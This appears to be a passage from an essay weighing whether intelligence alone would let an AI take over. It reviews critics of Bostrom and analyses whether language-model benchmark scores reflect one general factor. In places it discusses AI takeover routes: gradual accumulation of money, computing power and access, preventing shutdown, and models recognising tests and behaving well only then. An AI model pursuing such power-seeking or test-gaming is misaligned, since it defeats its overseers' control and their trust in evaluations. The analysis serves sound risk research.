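The scoring method tends to produce middling results. The raters chose "caution" 78.7% of the time, and 20 of the 25 assessments were "weakly" one thing or the other. All three raters agreed on 60% of the scores. A standard measure that corrects for chance agreement gives only 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement, though a measure better suited to such lopsided scores gives 0.67. Influential studies also tend to be those with striking positive results, a bias that Uuk and colleagues acknowledge.

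The evidence is old for this field. The search for studies ended in August 2025 and covered systems available up to the middle of that year, which the paper describes as now a generation behind the frontier. This matters for the verdict on situational awareness, which relies on a 2025 study by Mary Phuong and colleagues, the best-rated of the 19, in which the models failed the tests. But according to the 2026 safety report, models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests.

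Part of this disagreement is about what to count as a separate capability. Uuk and colleagues worry that a model may recognise a test because its training data contained the questions, which would not show that it knows anything about itself. This is a fair objection to the measurement, but a model that behaves well only during tests is a problem for its developer however it recognises them.

The verdicts don't establish whether any of these properties is a bottleneck. The studies mostly cover one property at a time, so they can't show whether an AI that lacked one could make up for it with the others. Uuk and colleagues don't claim to know how the properties combine, and they give no verdicts on hacking, AI research or technology research as separate abilities.

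Some of the eight are also propensities rather than capabilities. Uuk and colleagues say they mostly examine capabilities, but goal misgeneralisation, reward hacking and self-preservation describe what a system tends to do. The 2026 safety report separates capability, propensity and deployment environment, but defines two of the capabilities in its table, deception and oversight evasion, as kinds of behaviour. Shevlane and colleagues distinguish capability from propensity more clearly, with separate tests for whether a model seeks power, resists shutdown or colludes with other AIs.

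The mixture makes some results hard to interpret. A model that lets people switch it off may be unable to stop them, or it may be able to but not try. Only an inability would be a bottleneck. A developer who mistook not trying for inability might remove the safeguards from a system that could prevent its own shutdown.

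## The case that power comes mostly from other sources

The newer lists differ on which abilities an AI would need, but most rest on the assumption that enough of the right ones would make it powerful. Other critics doubt this. They think that most human power comes from inherited knowledge, institutions, physical resources and other people's cooperation, and that Bostrom and his defenders therefore overrate intelligence.

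### Elephants and mice

Bostrom argues in his chapter on superpowers that humans dominate the Earth because their mental faculties are slightly greater than those of other animals, so a superintelligence should have an overwhelming advantage over people. Ernest Davis (2014), in his review *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, answered that brains had already grown far more before humans appeared, without any comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare with people as a person compares with a mouse. Davis asked what would happen if the comparison were more like an elephant and a mouse. Elephants do not rule over mice, although their brains are roughly ten thousand times as heavy.

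Davis also thought that speed matters less than Bostrom supposed. A machine that runs a tenth as fast as another can still do everything the faster one can, given ten times as long.

*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a 2015 reply from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that Bostrom never claims every gain in intelligence brings a matching gain in power. His argument needs only a decisive advantage, like the one people have over chimpanzees without being all-powerful. MIRI also argues that the gap between a superintelligence and humans would be much larger than the one between elephants and mice. Bostrom estimates that hardware could run at least a million times faster than a brain, which would allow about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day, and that much extra time could decide a contest.

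*Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* points out that brain size is a poor measure of intelligence. Davis says that nobody has a useful measure of intelligence across species, so his elephant example can't show that intelligence brings little power. But this weakens Bostrom's case too, because he also starts from a comparison of brains. If brain size is a poor measure of intelligence, we can't infer much from the rise of humans about how much power extra intelligence brings.

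MIRI is right about speed, but only for work that consists of thinking. In a footnote to its reply, MIRI grants that if a breakthrough required a huge particle accelerator, the resources to build it might limit an AI more than its thinking speed did, and the AI would be easier to monitor. MIRI's main illustration is also a strange choice. MIRI imagines a person who travels a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they want, and who might come to dominate that world. But the traveller thinks no faster than anyone else there, and their advantage is a thousand years of other people's discoveries, which is what the critics say power comes from.

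A better example, from the other reply, is a company with a potion that makes its employees work ten times as fast. According to that reply, the company would take over the world unless the potion leaked or a rival bought it. A speed advantage is worth much less once competitors have it too.

### Three meanings of intelligence

MIRI also remarks that the link between intelligence and power becomes trivial if "intelligence" means a kind of power. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel notices this problem after defining intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. By that definition, he writes, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If intelligence instead means skill with abstract concepts, the most powerful people aren't the most intelligent, since physicists don't run the world.

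Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to beat others through ordinary commercial competition, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

A commenter answered that a physicist may be bad with people and a politician may know no physics, but one AI could have both sets of skills, and thousands of copies could work together. This is a good reply about skills, but authority isn't a skill, so a machine with all of a president's abilities would still not be president.

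*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay from 2018, contains a more detailed charge, that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three ways:

- Breadth is the ability to do most or all of the mental work that people can do.
- A single score is a measure of general mental effectiveness, like IQ.
- Planning skill is skill at prediction and at choosing means to an end.

Bostrom's argument that an AI would rapidly improve itself starts with breadth. Designing AI is one of the things people can do, so an AI that surpassed people at everything would be better at that too. But the next step requires a single score. If intelligence I grows in proportion to its current level, then

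dI/dt = kI, so I(t) = I₀e^(kt)

where I₀ is the starting level, t is time and k is a constant. A collection of separate skills has no single I to put in the equation. An AI with a high score might, on the other hand, do brilliantly on IQ tests and be useless at building AI.

The six superpowers also require breadth, since planning skill alone doesn't give an AI the ability to use language, do science or manipulate people. But Bostrom relies on planning skill when he says that a superintelligence could have an absurd goal, such as filling the universe with paperclips. The critique contends that an AI with every human ability could think critically about its own aims and would be very unlikely to keep such a goal. It rates each step of the argument under each meaning:

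| Step | Breadth | A single score | Planning skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid self-improvement | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All six superpowers | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

No column shows every step as likely, though the ratings are one critic's judgement. The objection about goals is the weakest part of the critique. As MIRI notes in its reply to Davis, an AI could understand human morality without adopting it, just as you can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. The critique also concedes too much to Bostrom about the superpowers. An AI that could do whatever a person can do would match human abilities, but Bostrom's standard is outdoing the rest of civilisation.

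The objection about self-improvement is more serious, but Bostrom's defenders can avoid it by dropping the single score. MIRI quotes a version of the self-improvement argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that doesn't use the word "intelligence". In his argument, systems that program better than people could build systems that program better still, and if programming ability goes along with other reasoning abilities, those would grow too. *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments* similarly suggests giving each ability its own growth rate, and predicts rapid growth unless all the abilities that matter for self-improvement hit a roadblock.

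That condition is too weak, because if the abilities depend on one another, a single roadblock is enough to hold up progress. An AI that invented training methods much faster would still have to wait for those methods to be tested. The repaired argument no longer changes the meaning of a word halfway through, but it needs evidence that getting better at programming also improves the other abilities.

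### Inherited knowledge

If intelligence alone made humans powerful, people would have been powerful for as long as they have had their present brains. One commenter in the *Superintelligence 8* discussion said the capabilities of people 20,000 years ago were closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes intelligence, the mental capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example by using technology. Most of the growth since the Stone Age has been in techne.

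The anthropologist Joseph Henrich makes the fullest case for this view in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He argues that humans succeed because they learn from one another, so that useful practices accumulate over generations, often without anyone knowing why they work. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of supplies in the Australian interior in 1861. They copied the local Yandruwandha people by eating nardoo, a fern, but did not know how to prepare it safely, and both died.

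Henrich thinks population size matters too. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia, its small population seems to have stopped making bone tools and some other complex equipment. He thinks this happened because people had too few others to learn from, though some archaeologists disagree.

Culture doesn't explain everything. Another commenter in the reading group pointed out that Stone Age people spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Something in the human mind also had to make accumulating knowledge possible. Commenters mentioned three candidates from the research literature: the abilities to use symbols, nest ideas inside one another, and share goals with others. All three are mental abilities, so a defender of Bostrom can say that culture is a product of a certain kind of intelligence. But if a small mental improvement mattered so much because it took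 humans past the threshold for accumulating knowledge, a further improvement might not matter as much unless there is another threshold to cross.

Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports the economist Glen Weyl's view that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in collective forms such as corporations, democracies and cultures. If so, a new AI would be competing with an existing superintelligence rather than with billions of separate people.

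An obvious reply is that AI can inherit human culture by training on what people have written. The commenter who compared early humans to chimpanzees agreed that a superintelligence could become extremely powerful by learning what civilisation knows. The commenter thought that nobody since Leonardo da Vinci has been a universal genius, because there is too much for one brain to learn. An AI doesn't have that limit. Karnofsky argued that copying could also create a large population of AIs.

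This reply is strong for written knowledge and numbers, but weaker for skills that nobody has written down. It doesn't apply to institutions at all, since an AI can read every book on company law without owning a company. Training data also don't automatically put an AI ahead of civilisation, because people still have their libraries and can use other AIs trained on the same text.

### AI as a normal technology

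In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or its ability to change the world around it. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades while people and organisations stay in control. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They consider superintelligence, as usually conceived, incoherent.

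In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor restated their thesis in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say a long chain of causes connects better AI to its effects on society, and people can intervene at many points along it. They don't expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI, to produce superintelligence. Many limits on an AI's power, they argue, lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. They also say a sudden breakthrough in AI shouldn't count against their view, which is about how slowly capability turns into effects.

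Narayanan and Kapoor's position conflicts directly with that of Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who argues in *Import AI 458* (2026) that people cannot treat AI as a normal technology if it advances as much as he expects. They could accept his forecast of capabilities and still reject his conclusion. To persuade them, he would have to show that the extra capability would get past the limits outside the AI system.

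They have some evidence that such limits can hold. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan recalls that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would overtake them within five years. Forecasts still show radiology growing for decades, and Narayanan says this doesn't seem to be because radiologists are better than AI at any identified skill. This is a good example of capability failing to turn into influence, though radiology AI wasn't trying to get around any limits.

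Narayanan also argues that greater intelligence may not help with every task, because most tasks are not like chess. In chess, limited calculation holds people back, so a computer can go far beyond them. Writing has intrinsic limits that more calculation won't remove. Medical research is limited by a shortage of knowledge, and someone has to run the trials. Even if he is right, an AI seeking power might need to be far better than people at only a few tasks that are like chess, and searching software for flaws is a plausible candidate.

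Another weakness is that the points of intervention work only if people use them. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits "are (and should be)" outside the AI, and they call their thesis a prescription as well as a prediction. A company that gives an AI wide access to its systems removes some of those limits, whatever they prescribe. The blogger dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, expects profit and the rivalry between the United States and China to speed AI past the obstacles to its spread. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply, accepts that adoption is often slow but argues that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

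### A hard world to predict

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

Their argument about forecasting is that good human teams are already close to the irreducible error, the error that remains even when a forecaster makes the best use of the available information. Suppose that the information makes an event 70% likely. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Lower is better. The expected scores of a forecaster who says 70% and one who says 60% are:

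0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

0.7 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.3 × 0.6² = 0.22

The perfect forecaster is barely ahead, and can't get below 0.21 without new information.

Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent, replied that evolution never selected people for making accurate forecasts, so there is no reason to think they forecast as well as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they were talking about trained people with modern tools, including AI, and that better data could improve everyone's forecasts. Alexander is probably right that unaided people fall short of the limit, but his argument doesn't establish how far short a well-equipped team falls. Even an improvement too small to notice on one question could be worth a lot over thousands of financial trades.

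Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, computer scientists then at Harvard, applied a similar argument to takeover in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* (2022). They argue that extra intelligence helps much less with long-term strategy than with short tasks, because the world is chaotic and small errors in a forecast grow. If errors double every month, for example, starting with information a thousand times more accurate extends a useful forecast by only about ten months, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. Barak and Edelman add that people could use AIs built for short tasks, such as writing code or analysing data. An AI with long-term goals of its own would then have to beat people with the same short-term advantages.

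But a strategist can succeed without predicting the distant future. A chess player can't see the end of the game from the opening, but can win by gaining small advantages and responding to what the opponent does. An AI could likewise collect money, computing power and access whenever it had the chance, without knowing exactly how it would use them. The point about people having AIs of their own is stronger, provided those AIs do what people want. They would be a much weaker defence if they shared the first AI's goals, or if people couldn't tell whether their advice was honest.

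Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022) brings together several of these objections. She argues that human success doesn't come from individual intelligence, and that many tasks may have little "headroom", or room to outperform people. For example, nobody can play noughts and crosses better than a careful adult. She also thinks people may prefer tools they can trust to AI agents with their own goals.

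Some replies are stronger than others. An AI could have a society of copies, so its success wouldn't have to come from individual intelligence either. *The Power of Intelligence* questions the assumption that a superintelligence would be almost unlimited, but grants that it would be suspicious if humans happened to be close to the ceiling. That would be a coincidence if it were true of every important task, but not if it were true of only some. People may stop distrusting AI agents if the agents are cheaper and seem to behave well.

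### Diminishing returns, scarcity and resistance

Critics often run together the claims that returns to intelligence diminish, that other inputs are scarce, and that the people who hold those inputs will resist. To see the difference, suppose an agent's power P depends on its intelligence I and its other resources R:

P = I^a × R^b

If power grows in proportion to intelligence raised to an exponent a, returns to intelligence diminish when a is less than 1. If a is ½, making an agent a hundred times as intelligent makes it ten times as powerful. That's still a large gain, so diminishing returns alone wouldn't save people from an AI that was far enough ahead. Davis's elephants and Grace's argument about headroom both bear on the claim that returns diminish. A stronger version of the claim is that there is a hard ceiling, as with the Brier score, beyond which extra intelligence adds nothing.

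Scarcity is better described by a different formula:

P = min(I, R)

On this view, power equals the smaller of two inputs, intelligence and resources, so an AI with plenty of intelligence gains nothing from more of it until it gets more resources. MIRI's example is a particle accelerator. Thinking faster doesn't answer this objection, so Bostrom's defenders have to rely on substitutes for resources, like those they propose for bodies and experience.

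Both formulas treat R as a fixed amount, but people control most of it and may take it away if they notice that an AI is becoming powerful. An AI that needs only a modest amount of computing power could still fail because nobody will sell it any, even when plenty is for sale. More intelligence might help it hide or negotiate, but might also make people more careful around it. Patel's point about authority and much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument belong here.

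The claim about resistance also depends the most on how a takeover happens. Grace distinguishes between a superhuman AI that destroys humanity rapidly and one that gradually gains control by accumulating power and resources. A sudden attempt would give people an obvious reason to fight back. In a gradual takeover, they might hand over resources one at a time because each decision was profitable. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions are slow to adopt new technology, and give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. But the same institutions might be just as slow to remove an AI they had come to depend on.

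## Whether one underlying ability lifts every skill

A formula such as P = I^a × R^b makes sense only if an agent's intelligence, I, is a single quantity. Psychologists have argued over whether this is true of people since 1904, when Charles Spearman reported that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. AI researchers have since applied his methods to language models. If one underlying ability improves every skill, an AI that lacked something on the critics' lists would probably gain it as it got smarter.

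### How to find a general factor

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each AI model and a column for each benchmark, or standard test. Rescaling each column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 stops a test with a wide range of scores from counting for more than the others. The next step is to calculate the correlation between every pair of columns. The correlation is 1 if scores on the two tests rise in exact proportion, and about 0 if a model's score on one doesn't help predict its score on the other.

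The next step, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component. Each rescaled test has a variance of 1, so n tests have a total variance of n, and the component's share is its own variance divided by n. When every pair of tests has the same positive correlation r, the best weights are equal and the share is

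(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Four tests that all correlate at 0.7 therefore give

(1 + 3 × 0.7) / 4 = 3.1 / 4 = 77.5%

Adding a fifth test that is unrelated to the other four lowers the best weighted sum's share of the total variance to 62%, even though the models haven't changed. The sum gives the new test no weight and still has a variance of 3.1, but the total variance is now 5.

The more tests there are, the less one unrelated test lowers the share of variance that the first principal component explains. If twenty tests all correlate with each other at 0.7, the share is 71.5%, and adding an unrelated twenty-first test lowers it only to 68.1%. So a high share doesn't rule out a skill that is quite separate from the rest, and the share doesn't measure skills that nobody tested.

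Factor analysis is a close relative of this method. It supposes that each score combines a general ability with something peculiar to the test:

score = λg + e

Here g is the general ability, λ is the test's "loading" on it, and e is everything else. If the e's are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. In the four-test example every loading is √0.7, or about 0.84, so g accounts for 70% of the variance in each test and the other 30% is specific to that test. There can be more than one factor. To decide how many to keep, researchers often run the same calculation on random numbers and keep only the factors larger than those the random numbers produce.

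### Three factors, or eight, or one

Early studies of language models found different numbers of underlying factors. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three among 29 models and 27 tasks, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling, while David Ilić found only one that year. The *ADELE technical blog* interprets this conflict as a sign that the tests didn't cover enough of the relevant abilities. The number also depends on the rule for deciding which factors to keep. Zhu (2026) notes in *One Capability or Many?* that a more lenient rule gave Maimon and colleagues eight factors from 60 models.

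Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) had the largest of these samples, with 591 models and twelve tests. The tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with model size. They preferred to call it a factor of achievement, meaning what models had learned, rather than intelligence. Ruan and colleagues (2024) used a model's scores on the main components to predict its performance on other tasks, including as an agent.

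Later work has mostly found one large factor and not much else:

| Analysis | Models | Tests | Share of variance on the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

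For comparison, Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives 40% to 60% as the usual range for people. Its 90% figure comes from five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, all areas that developers were working hard on. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers more varied tests, including video, games and operating a computer, which probably helps explain its lower figure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu both took their scores from the same public leaderboard, so neither independently confirms the other.

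Zhu's analysis is the most careful of these, because Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance and reported the hypotheses that failed. The leaderboard covered hundreds of models in July 2026, but only 96 rows had scores on all twelve tests, and some of those were the same model on different settings. The average correlation was 0.79. By the formula above, the first component's share of the variance should then be about 81%, close to the 79% that Zhu found. The first component had a variance of 9.53, compared with 1.79 in random data, and the second had 0.91, compared with 1.57 in random data, so by the usual rule only one factor was worth keeping.

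Four of the twelve tests stand in for paid work, such as professional documents and customer service. Zhu also hid each of these in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven tests. A plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variance in the hidden one, and a prediction with three factors accounted for 81%. That modest gain reversed under a different family of statistical models. Each prediction included the other three paid-work tests, so nobody knows how well academic tests alone would have done.

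The first component's share of the variance also depends on whether researchers analyse whole tests or the individual problems in them. *BenchScope* (2026) analysed individual problems in two programming tests. The first component accounted for 50.5% of the variance on SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix faults in real software, but only 16.5% on BigCodeBench. Luck and quirks tend to cancel out in averages over hundreds of problems, so abilities look more unified when researchers compare whole tests. However, most of the smaller components in *BenchScope* changed when the analysis used different models.

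### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI has turned the general factor into a running score. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one "general capability" scale. Epoch AI adapts item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. In a common form of the theory,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Researchers look for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores, so a model can get an index score without having taken every test, and they can compare models from different years even after the older tests have become too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the original method. Barry (2026),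 in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes a newer version with better-justified margins of error.

The scale's units are a convention, much like IQ points, so going from 150 to 160 may not be the same gain in ability as going from 130 to 140. The index still gives a sense of pace. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models not trained to do this have improved by 6 points a year.

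The index assumes a single dimension, so the evidence for one has to come from how well the index fits the data. Epoch AI reports that the scores the index predicts for individual tests closely match the real ones. Among benchmarks with enough models in common, the median correlation between models' rankings was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. If mathematics and coding were quite separate abilities, that gap should be much wider.

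### Newer models are better at almost everything

A model from 2025 beats a model from 2019 on almost any test, because developers have since used far more computing power, more data and better methods. Scores on two tests will therefore correlate strongly if the models span enough years, however little the tests have in common. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, while another covers only models since December 2024. With a narrower range, scores on one test can more easily diverge from scores on the others.

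Researchers can correct for this by fitting a trend over time to each test, then correlating how much better or worse each model did than its release date would suggest. In Krakauer's five tests, the average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71 and the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Zhu instead measured the largest of three factors as a share of the variance that the tests have in common, and it fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. Zhu's estimate of the drop is very uncertain, with an interval that runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. Ryan Kearns, whose method Zhu adapted, corrected for models' size and training rather than release date, and the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

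Much of the general factor remains after adjusting for release date. The adjustment may remove too much, since newer models really are more capable and it removes that progress too. It can also remove too little, because when a company releases a large, expensive model and a small, cheap one on the same day, the large one is usually better at everything.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has started to weaken. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among those from late 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. The later figure comes from four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few for any statistical test to confirm a change. Zhu's 79%, from a much larger sample that reaches into 2026, suggests that the factor is still there, though that sample pools models from different periods.

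### Does raising one skill raise another?

The studies above all compare different models with one another, so they don't show what happens to a model's other skills when its developer improves one of them. Similarly, the numbers of refrigerators and dentists correlate strongly across countries because rich countries have more of both, but a government can't get more dentists by buying refrigerators.

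A general factor can appear even when there is no general ability. Krakauer cites the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, who suggested in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small, independent abilities. If there are thousands of equally important abilities, and any two of four tests share 70% of the ones they use, the tests will correlate at 0.7 and the first component will account for 77.5% of the variance, as before. A developer who improved one small ability would raise scores only on the tests that use it.

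Epoch AI describes the same uncertainty in terms of two possible worlds, a "deep" one and a "contingent" one. In the deep world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, each ability has to be improved separately, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

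There is some evidence for each. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else, as we would expect in the contingent world. Early large language models, by contrast, learned to predict text from the web and then beat specialised programs at many language tasks that nobody had trained them for. The Epoch index rose faster after reasoning models arrived, which is also weak evidence for a deep ability, because a change in training method raised the combined score. But the combined score would have risen even if scores on only some of the tests had improved.

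Epoch AI's own analysis leans slightly the other way. Besides the general component, it found a much smaller one that was only borderline significant. Models that scored highly on it were good at acting as agents and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this hadn't made its models exceptional at mathematics.

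That is suggestive, but the analysis filled in missing scores with those of similar models, which could strengthen any existing pattern. Epoch AI thinks developers' spending on training data for particular industries is better evidence for the contingent world. Developers would have less reason to buy this data if general improvement were enough.

A cleaner experiment would be to train several copies of one model, each on a different skill, and see what else improved. If training in negotiation made a model better at managing a budget, that would be evidence of a shared ability, regardless of how scores correlate across models. Epoch AI proposes an easier test: find an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and see whether scores on it track the general component. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what developers have trained for.

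### General and jagged at once

A model's abilities can be "jagged", or uneven, compared with people's or compared with other models'. Correlations between models' test scores don't measure unevenness compared with people. If three models score 90, 95 and 99 on a mathematics exam and 10, 12 and 14 on a test of folding laundry, the correlation between the two tests is 0.998, even though all three fold laundry badly.

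Even with a strong general factor, models can also differ a good deal from each other. If the factor accounts for 75% of the variance in each test, the remaining 25% has a standard deviation half that of the scores. Across twelve tests, the typical gap between a model's best and worst results is then about 1.6 standard deviations of the scores, if these remainders are independent and normally distributed. A model of average general ability would be near the 79th percentile of all models on its best test and near the 21st on its worst.

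Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on the Epoch index, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics alone, a record at the time, but 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 leads with 167. If the separate scales rise at the same 14 points a year as the main index, the six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's mathematics and software engineering scores equals about five months of progress.

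Raw percentages make the unevenness look larger. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of the research-mathematics test FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Some of that gap may be because OSWorld 2.0 is a harder test. Item response theory is meant to correct for such differences in difficulty.

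Krakauer looked for specialisation directly by removing the first component from his five tests and correlating what remained. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and he takes this as a sign of specialised abilities under the general one. But the method itself produces most of this effect. The five tests have almost equal weights in the component, so once it is removed, each model's five remainders must add up to about zero, and five such remainders correlate with one another at about −0.25 on average. Krakauer's average was −0.24. Which tests correlated with each other is more informative than how many correlations were negative. Competition mathematics correlated positively with graduate-level science (+0.59), as did school arithmetic with writing short programs (+0.53), while school arithmetic and graduate-level science had a strong negative correlation (−0.80). These correlations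 come from only 19 models.

### The Playground study

Robots are a good test of the limits of a general factor, because physical skill seems so unlike answering questions. Still, we might expect some connection, since a language model can control a robot by writing code. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures how close the connection is.

Playground runs a ranking of robot-control systems called the Robot Intelligence Index. It works like a chess rating, in that the difference between two ratings gives the odds that one system will outscore the other on the same benchmark:

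odds = 10^(difference / 400)

Playground compared the robot ratings of 21 language models with their average percentiles across 13 independent coding benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.81, so models that were better at coding were usually better at controlling robots.

Playground then fitted a trend line to the 13 models that came out before October 2026 and checked the newer ones against it. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, rated 382 points higher than its coding scores predicted. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points above the line. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, was 237 above it, but that rating is based on a single robot benchmark.

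To test whether these models were smarter in ways that coding tests miss, Playground added a measure of general ability, the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, to its prediction. The gaps hardly changed for the two leaders. GPT-6.2 Astra was still 362 points above the trend and Fable 5.2 was 186 above it, and both stayed above it however Playground resampled the older models. A 362-point lead means odds of about 8 to 1 of beating a system on the trend with the same coding and general scores.

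Comparing generations of the same product gives even stronger evidence, because the larger gain in coding came with the smaller gain in robotics. GPT-6.2 Astra's average coding percentile was 86, up from 79 for GPT-6 Astra, and its robot rating was 317 points higher. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon improved much more on coding, from Gemini 4 Argon's 64 to 84, but gained only 70 points with robots.

Thirteen models are few for fitting a trend, particularly with two closely related predictors. The percentile scale also has a ceiling, so a big advance in coding by one of the best models may look small. Gemini 4 Carbon is the best evidence against this concern, because it sits close to the trend line with a coding percentile almost as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's. Playground also refitted the trend on each coding benchmark separately. GPT-6.2 Astra was 400 to 550 points above the trend on every benchmark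 that listed it, while older models were typically within 90 to 160 points.

The cause of this gap is less clear. Playground believes that developers now train their models specifically for robots, but concedes that public results can't confirm this. Some ability narrower than general intelligence but broader than robot control may instead have improved. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) links the earlier GPT-6 Astra's robot skill to a jump in its spatial reasoning, which also showed in its 3D models of houses and car parts. The results in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) fit this account. Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra overall, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads on building interactive 3D scenes, by 1318 points to 1271, and on Artificial Analysis' trial robotics test, by 79 to 75.

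If the gain came from training on robots, developers have to add physical skill deliberately, and an AI that improved only at coding would not have gained it. If it came from spatial reasoning, one improvement lifted a family of related skills, but not every skill. Neither explanation fits a single ability that lifts everything equally. Still, the correlation of 0.81 means that general progress took language models a long way with robots, even if they still fail at many of the hardest physical tasks.

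### Skills outside the table

Zhu's twelve tests cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, finding facts in long documents, following instructions, and the four kinds of paid work. Epoch AI's collection is wider and includes tasks in a simulated company and the factory-building game Factorio. Neither set measures whether people would keep an agreement with an AI for five years, or whether an AI could hold on to its money while a rival tried to take it, so we can't tell from the general factor whether these skills would improve along with the others.

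Even ordinary office work may follow the factor less closely than the benchmarks suggest. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models some of Epoch's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards Epoch expects of its staff. The top two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the Epoch index, and found that none met the standard.

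Hong and colleagues attribute the gap to how people make benchmarks. Designers often choose tasks that are hard for the best current AI, they prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the tests. All three habits could also inflate the general factor, since they favour the kinds of work in which developers are already improving their models at the same time. But these results don't show that real work requires a separate ability. The models that led the index also led the October test, and all of them may simply need to improve further.

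### Intelligence as one quantity

One number is a good summary of the skills that developers can test and train. A model that leads in mathematics is unlikely to be far behind the other leading models in coding, and the gap between GPT-6 Astra's scores suggests that any lag would be a matter of months. A list that treats ten cognitive abilities as ten separate obstacles to a takeover therefore probably counts some obstacles more than once. This is good support for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that mental skills overlap.

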